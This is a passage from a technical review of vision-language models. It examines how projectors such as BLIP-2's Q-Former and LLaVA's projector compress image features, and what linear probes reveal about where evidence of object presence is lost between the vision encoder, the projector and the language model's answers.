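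*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*W*_Q *z*ᵢ · *W*_K *v*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*W*_Q *z*ᵢ · *W*_K *v*ₘ / √*d*)

and receives the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *W*_V *v*ⱼ. The matrices *W* are learned, and *d* is the length of the vectors in the dot product.

4. A small feed-forward network then transforms each query on its own.
5. After the last block, a linear layer widens the 32 vectors to the width of the language model, which receives them ahead of the question.

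The weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1 over all positions, so a larger weight for one patch leaves less for the others. With 257 positions, each patch contributes 0.4% of the sum if all scores are equal. To contribute half, a patch's score must exceed all the others by ln 256, or about 5.5. A patch showing a small dog can reach that score if training has produced a query that responds strongly to dogs. The same operation helps explain why a Q-Former's outputs have no fixed places in the image. For example, output 7 may describe the top left corner in one photograph and a person's face in another.

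What the 32 vectors retain depends on training. Li, Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2's Q-Former on 129 million images with captions, in two stages. The first stage has no large language model and combines three tasks:

- Each image's output has to match its own caption better than other captions. Only the best-matching of the 32 vectors counts.
- The Q-Former has to write the caption. The text positions have no direct access to the encoder, so the queries have to extract everything that the caption mentions.
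- The Q-Former has to classify pairs of images and captions as matching or not, and the wrong pairs include deliberately similar ones.

In the second stage, a frozen language model has to write the caption from the 32 vectors. Li, Li and colleagues describe the result as a bottleneck that passes on the most useful information and removes irrelevant information, where "useful" means useful for captions. If a photograph's caption is "two people having dinner", these tasks do little to make the queries keep evidence of a fork on the table. The matching task comes closest to a test of object presence, because a wrong caption may name something that is not in the picture.

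### What must compression discard?

Projectors differ greatly in how much they compress the image. The first three rows use figures from Li, Tang and colleagues. Idefics2's projector is a perceiver resampler, which is closely related to the Q-Former. Qwen2.5-VL's projector merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector.

| Model | Encoder output | Projector output | Numbers out per number in |
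| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.70 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.40 |
| BLIP-2 with CLIP's encoder | 257 × 1,024 | 32 × 768 | 0.09 |

A Q-Former is a continuous function from a space of 263,168 dimensions to one of 24,576. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any such function gives the same output for some pairs of different inputs, and therefore loses information. But the encoder's outputs for real photographs occupy a tiny part of the input space, so the theorem doesn't imply that any two real photographs give the same output.

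The theorem also doesn't establish whether information about particular objects, such as dogs or forks, is lost. Recording which of MSCOCO's 80 object categories are in a photograph takes at most 80 bits, and a Q-Former's output of 24,576 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 393,000, so it has ample room for object presence. Whether it keeps this information depends on its training, and only experiments can show whether the information survives in a form that the language model can read.

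### Why the question has to stay fixed for InstructBLIP

When BLIP-2 answers a question, its Q-Former receives no text, so an image produces the same 32 vectors whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) feeds the question into the Q-Former together with the queries. The question and queries interact in the self-attention layers, which affects what the queries gather from the image in the next cross-attention layer. The question also goes to the language model, as usual.

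To measure the benefit, Dai and colleagues trained versions without this input. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the language model, accuracy dropped from 60.5% to 55.2% on ScienceQA, from 52.2% to 36.8% on a set of video questions, and from 49.2% to 48.2% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The question therefore changes what the 32 vectors contain, but how much this matters depends on the task.

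This can make probe results misleading. On POPE's mixture of questions, a probe on the encoder's output or on LLaVA's projector output stays at 50% accuracy. InstructBLIP's projector output may carry the object's name, which the probe can combine with the image or use alone. Accuracy could therefore rise from 50% before the projector to 80% after it, even if the projector preserved nothing unusual about the image.

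If every image comes with the same question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", the projector's output depends only on the encoder's vectors, so the data-processing inequality applies again. The result holds only for that question. InstructBLIP might keep evidence of a small dog when the question mentions dogs and drop it when the user asks for a description. A probe meant to explain hallucinations in captions should therefore use the projector's outputs for the captioning instruction.

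### Naming the central object in four models

Chandhok and colleagues published the most complete comparison across projector types. They tested seven models, four of which have all the parts needed here. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use Q-Formers, while LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT use LLaVA-style projectors. All four have language models of about 7 billion parameters.

They trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, which they call the decoder, averaging the vectors over all positions in each case. They also asked the model "What is the central object in the image?" with a list of choices, and matched its reply to the nearest class name. Every task of this kind had 15 classes, so random guessing would score about 7%.

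Two datasets, PaintSkills and Pascal VOC, required only coarse distinctions. PaintSkills consists of artificial scenes, and the encoder and projector probes of all four models scored between 99.2% and 99.9% on it. Pascal VOC has photographs of everyday things such as bicycles, bottles, cows and horses, but not sheep. The tests of fine distinctions used 15 dog breeds from Stanford Dogs and 15 bird species from CUB.

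| Collection and model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pascal VOC** | | | | |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.3 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| **Dog breeds** | | | | |
| BLIP-2 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
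| LLaVA-1.5 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| **Bird species** | | | | |
| BLIP-2 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 92.2 | 94.0 | 60.7 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |

On Pascal VOC, accuracy changes by at most one point across the projector, and for the two Q-Former models it goes up. A linear probe could still name the main object after the image was compressed to 32 vectors and those were averaged into one. The large drops come after the projector, with BLIP-2 falling from 99.0% at the projector to 57.3% at the decoder and 38.0% in its answers. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to BLIP-2's lack of instruction tuning, since the instruction-tuned InstructBLIP does much better.

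The LLaVA models lose between 3 and 5 points of accuracy on fine distinctions at the projector. The probes are wider after LLaVA's projector than before it, and the bird dataset had only about 500 training images, so part of this loss may come from the probes. But the loss is fairly consistent. On dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 3.2, 4.0 and 4.1 points with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, each of which needs its own projector. If the projector blurs similar things together, it might also make a motorcycle harder to tell from a scooter, and such confusion is a common source of wrong "Yes" answers.

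The drop from projector to decoder on dogs and birds is at least ten times as large, and the model's answers are even less accurate. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the joint training of the projector and language model. Only 0.17% of the data used to fine-tune LLaVA concerns dog breeds, and they cite earlier work showing that language models can classify fine-grained categories when the input is text. However, their decoder probe averages over all positions, which could hide breed information that is readable at only a few.

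They also ran a control with shuffled labels on LLaVA-NeXT but not on the Q-Former models. On Pascal VOC, the probes scored 10.4% at the encoder, 10.6% at the projector and 15.5% at the decoder. These scores are low, as expected, but with roughly 2,100 test images they are too far above the 7% that uniform guessing would give to be luck. An uneven mix of classes could explain the difference, because a probe can beat uniform guessing by always choosing the most common class. On dog breeds, the scores were between 4.7% and 6.1%.

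### From the central object to object presence

Naming the central object is easier than judging whether an object is present. One of the 15 names is always right, so the model can't hallucinate in the usual way, by answering "Yes" about a missing object. An object at the edge of the picture is never the correct answer, so a projector could pass this test while losing information about everything except the main subject.

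Chandhok and colleagues also probed the models on MSCOCO photographs, which show busier scenes, and the probes were less accurate at both stages. LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.9% at the encoder and 74.9% at the projector, LLaVA-NeXT 77.5% and 74.5%, and InstructBLIP 77.5% and 78.5%. Replacing the background with plain black raised the projector scores by about 12 points in all three models, and the encoder scores of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP by a similar amount. This suggests that clutter makes objects harder to detect and that most of the difficulty arises before the projector.

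The same experiment shows how much a probe can learn from an object's surroundings. When the researchers replaced the object with a silhouette and kept the background, the probe on InstructBLIP's projector output still identified the object correctly in 69.4% of the photographs. Accuracy was 46.9% with the silhouette on a white background, so the original background added 22.5 percentage points to what the probe achieved from the outline alone.

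The two projector designs differed slightly on corrupted images. Chandhok and colleagues corrupted the Pascal VOC photographs in seven ways, using noise, blur and snow. On average, LLaVA-NeXT's probe lost 7.6 points at the encoder and 8.4 at the projector, while InstructBLIP's lost 2.7 at both. The researchers suggest that cross-attention makes the output of InstructBLIP's Q-Former more stable. But LLaVA-NeXT's probe lost less than one point more at the projector than at the encoder, and the two models have different encoders, so the projector is only one possible reason for the difference in robustness.

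### Neighbours and reconstructed patches

*Lost in Embeddings* is less reassuring about projectors. Li, Tang and colleagues measured how much the projector rearranges image embeddings relative to one another and how well a second network can undo the projection. They did not train probes for object classes.

For the first measure, they averaged each image's vectors before and after the projector and found its *k* nearest neighbours among the other images at each stage. The overlap ratio is the share of neighbours that stay the same:

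*R*(*x*, *k*) = |*N*_before(*x*, *k*) ∩ *N*_after(*x*, *k*)| / *k*

The overlap ratio is the share of an image's *k* nearest neighbours that are still among its *k* nearest after the projection. If two of three remain, the ratio is 67%. Across three collections of photographs, the ratios for LLaVA and Idefics2 were around 50%, and LLaVA's highest was 61.6%, at *k* = 100. For Qwen2.5-VL, about 90% of the neighbours changed.

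The researchers then checked whether these changes made the vectors worse at finding similar images. They used each bird photograph in CUB as a query and counted how often its five nearest neighbours included a photograph of the same species.

| Model | Before the projector | After the projector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

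LLaVA's retrieval score fell by about a fifth. The paper's text gives the fall as 41.4%, which does not match the figures in its table. Qwen2.5-VL had the most disturbed neighbourhoods, but its score more than doubled. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model, which made the projected vectors more meaningful than the unprojected ones. Part of the gain also depends on the similarity measure. With the inner product instead of the distance between vectors, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose only from 24.2% to 26.7%.

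These results are compatible with probes that find almost no loss, because nearest neighbours depend on distances in all directions, while a linear probe needs only one direction. In a small example, three images are each represented by two numbers. The first is 1 if the image contains a dog and −1 if not, and the second measures something else, such as brightness. The projector divides the second number by 10.

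| Image | Dog | Before the projector | After the projector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | yes | (1, 3) | (1, 0.3) |
| C | no | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.05) |

Before the projector, A's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 2.06, while B is 3 away. After it, the nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 0.3. The overlap ratio for A with *k* = 1 is therefore zero, even though retrieval has improved. The reverse step would damage retrieval. In both directions, the probe that uses the sign of the first number is always right. More generally, if the projector multiplies vectors by an invertible matrix *P*, every linear probe *w* before it has an exact equivalent after it, since *w* · *x* = (*P*⁻ᵀ*w*) · (*P**x*). The distances, however, can change almost arbitrarily.

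A high overlap ratio doesn't guarantee that small objects survive the projector, just as a low one doesn't show that they are lost. Suppose each image has a third number that is 0.01 if there is a fork and −0.01 if there isn't, and the projector sets it to zero. Every image keeps the same neighbours, but the fork can no longer be detected.

For the second measure, Li, Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict the encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output, and took the squared error as a sign of lost information. The average error on MSCOCO was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. They had rescaled the vectors by the mean and standard deviation of the data, so if the error is averaged over the numbers in each vector, always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. In that case, the network recovered over 90% of the variation in LLaVA's patch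 vectors, about a fifth in Idefics2's and none in Qwen2.5-VL's. Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.069 on all five collections they report, which also suggests that its network learned nothing.

That failure may be due more to the reconstruction network than to the projector. For LLaVA, whose projector preserves the number of patches, they used a simple three-layer network, but the compressing projectors needed transformers. When they also tried a transformer on LLaVA, the transformer's error on one collection was 0.237, compared with 0.050 for the simple network. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate information lost in the projector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

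Comparisons within one model are more useful. The researchers used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, with the part of each image that answers a question marked. For LLaVA, higher error in the marked patches went with less accurate answers, while higher error elsewhere went with slightly better ones. For example, when asked "What is the fifth number?", LLaVA answered "18". The fifth number was 8, and several patches showing it were among the ten with the highest error. For Idefics2, higher error anywhere went with worse answers, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relation.

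Images with higher reconstruction error also tended to get worse captions. For Idefics2, captions scored 66.1 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, for the quarter of MSCOCO images with the lowest error and 40.8 for the quarter with the highest. For LLaVA, the scores were 87.0 and 74.0. Across individual images, the correlation between reconstruction error and CIDEr was weak, at −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA. Crowded images may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, so these results do not show that the projector caused the poor captions.

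Reconstruction error, like neighbour overlap, can fail to reveal the loss of a small feature. In the three-number example, predicting zero for the fork would add only 0.0001 to the squared error. LLaVA's low error suggests that its projector keeps most of the encoder's information, but the projector could still drop faint evidence of a small object. A probe trained on fork labels would detect that loss if the fork was decodable before the projector.

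### Location in the Q-Former

An older study shows what a Q-Former can fail to encode. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Space*, tested whether the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP represent where things are. Their text goes into the Q-Former together with the image, and the probe reads all 32 output vectors joined end to end. It had three tasks:

- Predict the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes.
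- Decide whether a caption about the spatial relation between two things is true.
- Decide whether a described object lies in a named cell of a 3 × 3 grid, such as "top left".

They trained each probe twice. In the frozen condition only the linear layer learned. In the joint condition the Q-Former learned as well.

| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, joint | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, joint |
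| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a region | 30.3 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 69.3 |
| Spatial relations (guessing: 50) | 65.0 | 80.5 | 55.7 | 77.0 |
| Grid cells (guessing: 50) | 69.5 | 81.4 | 63.1 | 80.9 |

People scored 92.3% on the grid task. The frozen Q-Formers did much worse, though better than chance. Joint training changes the network, so it no longer probes the original model, but it shows that the encoder supplies enough information about location and that 32 vectors can hold it. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the frozen Q-Formers' poor scores to their training objectives and recommend objectives that emphasize individual objects more.

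A more complex probe closed part of the gap for InstructBLIP. On the grid task, a four-layer probe scored 69.3%, compared with 63.1% for a one-layer probe, while BLIP-2's score rose by only about one point. The researchers attributed InstructBLIP's improvement to the probe, but it could equally mean that instruction tuning left the location in the vectors in a less accessible form. Earlier layers of the Q-Former gave no better results than the last on the spatial-relations task, so the later layers did not discard a location that was readable earlier.

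BLIP-2's advantage over InstructBLIP may be partly due to the choice of Q-Formers. The researchers took BLIP-2's Q-Former from the end of its first training stage, when it had just learned to classify whether an image and a caption match, which is close to what two of the three tasks require. InstructBLIP's Q-Former had been trained further to provide input to a language model. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect that it lost fine detail during this training because the language model could do well without that detail.

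The grid task in *Lost in Space* tests an object's location rather than its presence. The described object is in the image whether the right answer is "true" or "false", so a Q-Former that encoded every object but no positions would score 50%. The paper's results are therefore compatible with the 99.0% that Chandhok and colleagues measured for the central object at BLIP-2's projector. Their four-way test of relative position gave 50.4% at BLIP-2's encoder and 50.0% at its projector, but they averaged over positions, which removes much of the evidence at the encoder.

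In 2024, Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared how well the frozen BLIP-2 probe located regions across MSCOCO's broad groups of objects, such as vehicles and furniture. It did better on groups with larger objects (a rank correlation of 0.84) and worse on groups whose objects tend to lie further from the centre (−0.51). They infer that the Q-Former summarises the most central things in the image and neglects outliers. This inference is tentative, because there are only about a dozen groups and large objects are easier for any method to locate. If it is right, the projector is most likely to lose information about the presence of objects away from the centre, which Chandhok and colleagues' question about the central object doesn't test.

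### Object presence on Q-Former outputs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a probe for object presence on Q-Former outputs. The nearest recent result, in *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses no trained probe and comes from InstructBLIP's states inside the language model, after the projector. The paper compares methods for detecting hallucinated objects. One of these, from earlier work, multiplies the state at each image position by the language model's output matrix to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The score for "dog" is its highest probability at any image position.

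The researchers asked InstructBLIP to describe MSCOCO photographs and scored each object it mentioned. The score separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUC of 81.6%, compared with 73.5% for LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP's 32 vectors therefore carry substantial evidence about which of its own mentions are correct, and the score detects it without a trained classifier. This result is a lower bound on that evidence, since a trained probe could also find evidence that does not align with the object's name, such as "dog".

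On POPE the same score reached only 52.0% for InstructBLIP and 54.4% for LLaVA-1.5, which is close to guessing. These low scores do not show that the evidence was missing. Lai and colleagues describe POPE as a test that goes beyond object words, and the word they score there seems to be the model's "Yes" or "No", which an image position is unlikely to predict.

A researcher could test directly whether the projector loses object presence using existing materials, namely BEAF's edited photographs with and without a given object. Asking the same question about that object each time would keep differences in wording from affecting InstructBLIP's 32 vectors. The researcher would then train probes of equal width on the encoder's 257 vectors and on those 32, and report the results for small objects separately.

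## What happens to object presence inside the language model?

Projectors seem to pass most of the evidence about prominent objects on to the language model. That evidence is spread over hundreds of image tokens, and it can affect the first word of the answer only if it reaches the last token of the prompt.

### Two curves for the same layers

A probe on the image tokens and a probe on the last token can give very different accuracy curves over the same layers, because information has to move from one place to the other. Attention does the moving. In each layer, an attention head computes for the last token the sum

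Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *W*_V *h*ⱼ

where *h*ⱼ is the state at position *j*, *W*_V is a learned matrix, and the weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1. A linear map of this sum then becomes part of the last token's new state. The usual name for *W*_V *h*ⱼ is the "value" at position *j*. Suppose a dog covers 20 patches and a probe detects it easily at those positions. The last token still receives no evidence of the dog if the weights on the 20 positions are close to zero, or if *W*_V cancels the direction that the probe reads.

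The evidence may also travel in two steps, from the image to the question and then to the last token. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that vision-language models store global information about the image at the positions of the user's request, such as "describe the image". Theodoridis and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that the last token attends mainly to text tokens. According to *Seeing but Not Believing*, shallow layers attend mostly to text, while deeper layers attend to the small image regions that hold the relevant evidence. The last token's curve should therefore start at chance and rise largely in the middle of the network.

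The image tokens start as the projector's output, so their curve can be high from the beginning. The model doesn't use their final states, because the language-model head uses only the last token. Training therefore doesn't push the model to keep any information in those states.

| | Image tokens | Last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first layer | the projector's output | the same vector for every image |
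| Information from the question | none, if the image comes first | yes |
| Where the final state goes | nowhere | to the language-model head |
| A fall in probe accuracy in late layers | harmless if the evidence has already moved | can cause a wrong answer |

### Masked dogs in LLaVA-1.5

Li, Zhou and colleagues measured object presence inside LLaVA-1.5-7B at layers 1, 16 and 32. They tested their dog probes on the 177 masked photographs. At each layer, one probe received the average of the image tokens and another received the average of the text tokens. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" for the same images.

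The image-token probes became less accurate with depth, while the text-token probes improved after one layer and kept their accuracy better in deeper layers. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention, which gradually adds visual information to the text that follows the image. Every probe was more accurate than the model's answers.

| Measurement on the 177 masked photographs | Accuracy | Correct images | 95% confidence interval |
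| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on image tokens, highest | 100% | 177 | 98% to 100% |
| Probe on image tokens, lowest | 94.92% | 168 | 91% to 97% |
| The model's own answers | 80.79% | 143 | 74% to 86% |

They conclude that the language-model head causes the hallucinations by failing to turn accurate internal states into correct words. The gap of 25 images is too large to be sampling error, but the experiment doesn't establish that the head is at fault.

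The 94.92% comes from a probe on the averaged image tokens, but the head receives only the last token, for which the experiment has no separate probe. If attention failed to carry the evidence to the last token in those 25 images, the head had no evidence to turn into an answer. The text-token probe is closer to a test of what the head receives because its average includes the last token, but that average also includes every other text token. The probe could therefore succeed using evidence stored at the word "dog" in the question, even if none of that evidence reached the last token.

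A second problem is that the test set contains no dogs, so a probe that leans towards "absent" scores well on it. For example, the text tokens' vectors before the first layer are identical for every image, so a probe on them must give all 177 photographs the same answer and would score either 0% or 100%. The model leans towards "Yes", as shown by its many false "Yes" answers on masked photographs of other objects. Some of the gap may therefore come from a difference in cut-off between the model and the probe, which was trained on equal numbers of images with and without dogs.

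Li, Zhou and colleagues support their conclusion with the scores that the model gives to object words while writing captions. For a photograph of a remote control, a bed and a person, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other absent objects, apparently because they often appear with remote controls. This shows a bias in the output, but the score for "TV" is the dot product of the last token's state and the head's row for "TV", so the bias could be in either of them. If earlier layers have already added something typical of televisions to the state, the score will be high even if the row is unbiased.

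Dogs may also not represent the failures that the paper set out to explain. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly for 81% of the masked dogs but only 49% of the masked objects in the larger benchmark. The paper therefore probes a kind of object on which the model does comparatively well, and has no probes for the objects that it gets wrong about half the time.

### An older probe on the last token

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, measured how well the main subject of a photograph can be identified from LLaVA-1.5-7B's last token. They trained linear classifiers on the states after the model's last layer, once with the average of all tokens and once with the last token alone, and compared the results with a linear classifier on CLIP.

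| Input to the classifier | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Flowers (102 species) | Cars (196 models) | Caltech101 (101 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.2% | 98.6% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| LLaVA's last layer, all tokens averaged | 77.1% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 97.3% |
| LLaVA's last layer, last token | 76.9% | 94.5% | 81.0% | 96.7% |

The last token scores within two points of the average on every dataset, so most information about the main subject seems to reach it. This makes the explanation of Li, Zhou and colleagues more plausible, though recognizing that a dog is absent is a different task from identifying the subject of a portrait.

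Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly preserves the information needed for classification, but the error rate rose from 14.8% to 22.9% on ImageNet and doubled on cars. It barely changed on Caltech101, whose classes are easier to tell apart. The loss therefore mainly affects fine distinctions, as it did at the projector.

The model's own answers were far less accurate than either probe. The best method of getting an ImageNet label out of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 47.6%. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the projector on ImageNet, using written class names as the target and leaving the language model and its head frozen, and accuracy rose to 85.7%. The same head could therefore produce many more correct labels after a change much earlier in the network. A gap between the probe and the answer shows a mismatch between the states and the head, and training can repair it by changing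 either one. This makes it hard to attribute the fault to the head, even when a probe on the last token succeeds.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chandhok and colleagues, whose output probe on the same model did badly on dog breeds and bird species, since flowers and cars also require fine distinctions. A probe may fail only because it was hard to train or the prompt was unsuitable, so the low figures for dogs and birds are weaker evidence of information loss inside the language model than they seem.

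For coarse categories, larger language models lose less accuracy between the projector and the output. Chandhok and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on Pascal VOC. Probe accuracy at the projector stayed between 96.2% and 96.6%. At the language model's output, it rose with size from 94.1% to 95.7% and 97.0%, so the largest model showed no loss. The accuracy of the models' written answers was within 0.1 points of the output probe's each time.

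### Pedestrians and barrels at six distances

Theodoridis and colleagues ran the most complete test of object presence inside language models. They probed every layer, using images with and without the object. For some comparisons, they also trained probes on the last token alone.

They tested six models. Three are general-purpose, with about two billion parameters each (Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL). The other three are specialised, with nearly four billion each. DriveFusionQA was trained for driving, and the two versions of VST were trained for spatial reasoning, one of them with an extra stage of reinforcement learning. These three use the same design of vision encoder and language model, from the Qwen2.5 family, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement among three unrelated models would be.

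In their simulated street scenes, the pedestrian or traffic barrel stands 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the camera. There are 500 images with the object and 500 without it at each distance. The weather varies, but none of the scenes is set at night. The prompt asked "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" or the same question about a traffic barrel, told the model to answer with a single word, and listed "Yes" and "No" as the options.

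Each combination of model, layer, object and distance had its own probe. A pedestrian probe for 50 metres therefore learned only from pedestrians 50 metres away, and its accuracy shows how well a probe trained for that distance can detect them. A single probe for all distances might do worse.

The curves have much the same shape for both objects and in all six models:

- In the first layers of the vision encoder, accuracy is at chance.
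- It then climbs quickly. By the middle-to-late encoder layers it is nearly perfect at 5 to 20 metres, and it stays high through the projector and the language model.
- At 30 to 50 metres it levels off lower, so the difference between near and far objects arises in the encoder.
- In the early layers of the language model, accuracy stays where the encoder left it. In the middle layers it rises for distant objects, though it never catches up with the accuracy for near ones.

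Theodoridis and colleagues write that they could hardly tell from the curves where one component ended and the next began. For a pedestrian close to the camera, neither the projector nor any layer of the language model stands out as the place where information about the pedestrian's presence is lost.

Differences of a few points between neighbouring layers mean little, because each probe was tested on 100 images. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was on average 7.9 points below the measured accuracy. The standard deviation over the ten training runs averaged 0.02, but that reflects only the randomness in training.

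### Why accuracy rises for distant objects

An object's height and width in the image are inversely proportional to its distance, so a pedestrian at 50 metres covers about a hundredth of the area covered at 5 metres. Based on the size measured at 30 metres, the pedestrian would cover roughly 29 × 55 pixels at 50 metres, less than 0.1% of the image. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the language model can improve the representation of such objects because the question gives it information about what to look for.

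This applies most directly to the last token. If the last token gives the single patch with a distant pedestrian an attention weight of 0.1, that patch contributes about 58 times as much as it does to an average over 576 patches. The probes inside the language model also received the last token, so their accuracy could rise in the middle layers even if the image tokens never changed. The rise would reflect better pooling of the patches, and would show that the encoder had recorded more about distant pedestrians than the averaged patches revealed.

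The image tokens may improve too. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied the values at the image positions, which later text positions read to get information from the image. They worked with LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and a version of LLaVA-NeXT, and describe the results for LLaVA-OneVision as typical. In one test, they used the language model's vector for a class name to select the image positions whose values matched it best, then measured the overlap between this region and the true outline of the object. Averaged over classes, the score was 51.1 for the projector's output and 54.6 for the best values in the language model. On a similar test with phrases that describe one particular object, the scores were 59.6 and 64.8.

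Since the image came before the text, the question could not have caused this improvement. But the comparison favors the language model, because it sets the best attention head from any layer against a single projector output, and the maximum of many noisy scores tends to be too high. On the class-name test, the best values were also below the 59.1 scored by the original vision encoder, before it was fine-tuned for LLaVA-OneVision.

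When Liu and colleagues put text before the image, so that the image tokens could receive information from it, the image tokens' values improved on three kinds of test. Information about what to look for seems to help the image tokens too, but they usually can't receive it because the question comes after the image.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) gives another sign that language models continue the encoder's work. The researchers switched off parts of self-attention in three models with CLIP-based encoders. CLIP's vectors normally contained semantic information that the language model could read directly. When the researchers reduced the exchange of information between patches, the language model largely made up for it.

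Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main bottleneck for distant objects, and they attribute part of the problem to the language model, which does not compensate enough. Their encoder probes read averaged patches, so their evidence for a bottleneck applies only to the average. A probe that classified each patch separately might find distant pedestrians in the encoder that averaging hides. If so, the language model would account for more of the errors.

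### Probes against the models' answers

To compare probes with answers fairly, Theodoridis and colleagues trained new probes on the last token alone, after the final normalisation. The language-model head receives this same vector, which was not probed in the masked-dog experiment. The table gives the percentages for objects 5 metres away. The encoder columns are for probes on averaged patches from the last encoder layer.

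| Model | Pedestrian: encoder probe | Pedestrian: last-token probe | Pedestrian: answers | Barrel: encoder probe | Barrel: last-token probe | Barrel: answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5 | 94.9 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VST | 99.5 | 99.7 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
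| VST with reinforcement learning | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| DriveFusionQA | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

For barrels, the last-token probes were right at least 99.6% of the time in every model, yet four of the six models answered wrongly for between 9 and 18 of the 100 test images. In those cases the last token clearly contained the information needed to answer, but the head's fixed direction or cut-off did not suit it. Qwen3-VL and DriveFusionQA show that this gap between probes and answers is avoidable. InternVL3.5's results for pedestrians suggest two smaller problems, one between the encoder and the last token, where accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.8%, and one between the last token and the answers, where it fell to 87.0%.

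These are averages over images with and without the object, so they don't show how many of the errors were hallucinations and how many were misses. The probe also has an advantage over the head because it was trained on 800 images to make one distinction, whereas the head has to handle every question a user might ask.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects accuracy. In a second test, Theodoridis and colleagues asked the bare question, without the instruction or the list of options, and took whichever of "Yes" and "No" the model gave the higher probability. Accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of model and object. For VST without reinforcement learning, it fell from 85% to 56% on barrels, not far above guessing. The images were the same, and the encoder and projector in these models don't receive the question, so their outputs didn't change and the extra errors must have come from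 the language model.

A 15-point gap between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's answers therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model. The researchers report results for the better prompt, so their gaps are conservative. The probes' accuracy might also change with the prompt, because the last token's state depends on the text before it.

### From simulated streets to photographs

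Theodoridis and colleagues also applied the pedestrian probes to 168 real street scenes from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars in traffic. They used the probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres, without retraining them. The pedestrians in the real scenes were 2.5 to 7.5 metres away.

| Model | Correct out of 168 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5 | 138 | 82.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 137 | 81.5% |
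| Qwen3-VL | 151 | 89.9% |
| VST | 164 | 97.6% |
| VST with reinforcement learning | 163 | 97.0% |
| DriveFusionQA | 164 | 97.6% |

This is good evidence that the probes did not merely learn how the simulator draws people. The three models that score about 97% are the ones that share a design, so their lead over the others may come from that design rather than from their special training. The lower scores need not mean that the other models encode real pedestrians badly, because the probes standardise their input with averages from simulated images, and a uniform shift between simulated and real scenes would move the cut-off. Retraining only the probe's intercept on a few photographs would show how much of the drop this shift explains.

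The test covers only near pedestrians, so it leaves the weakness at 30 to 50 metres untested on real images. That weakness matters most for driving and is the closest analogue to the problem of small objects in everyday photographs.

### Does visual information survive to the last layer?

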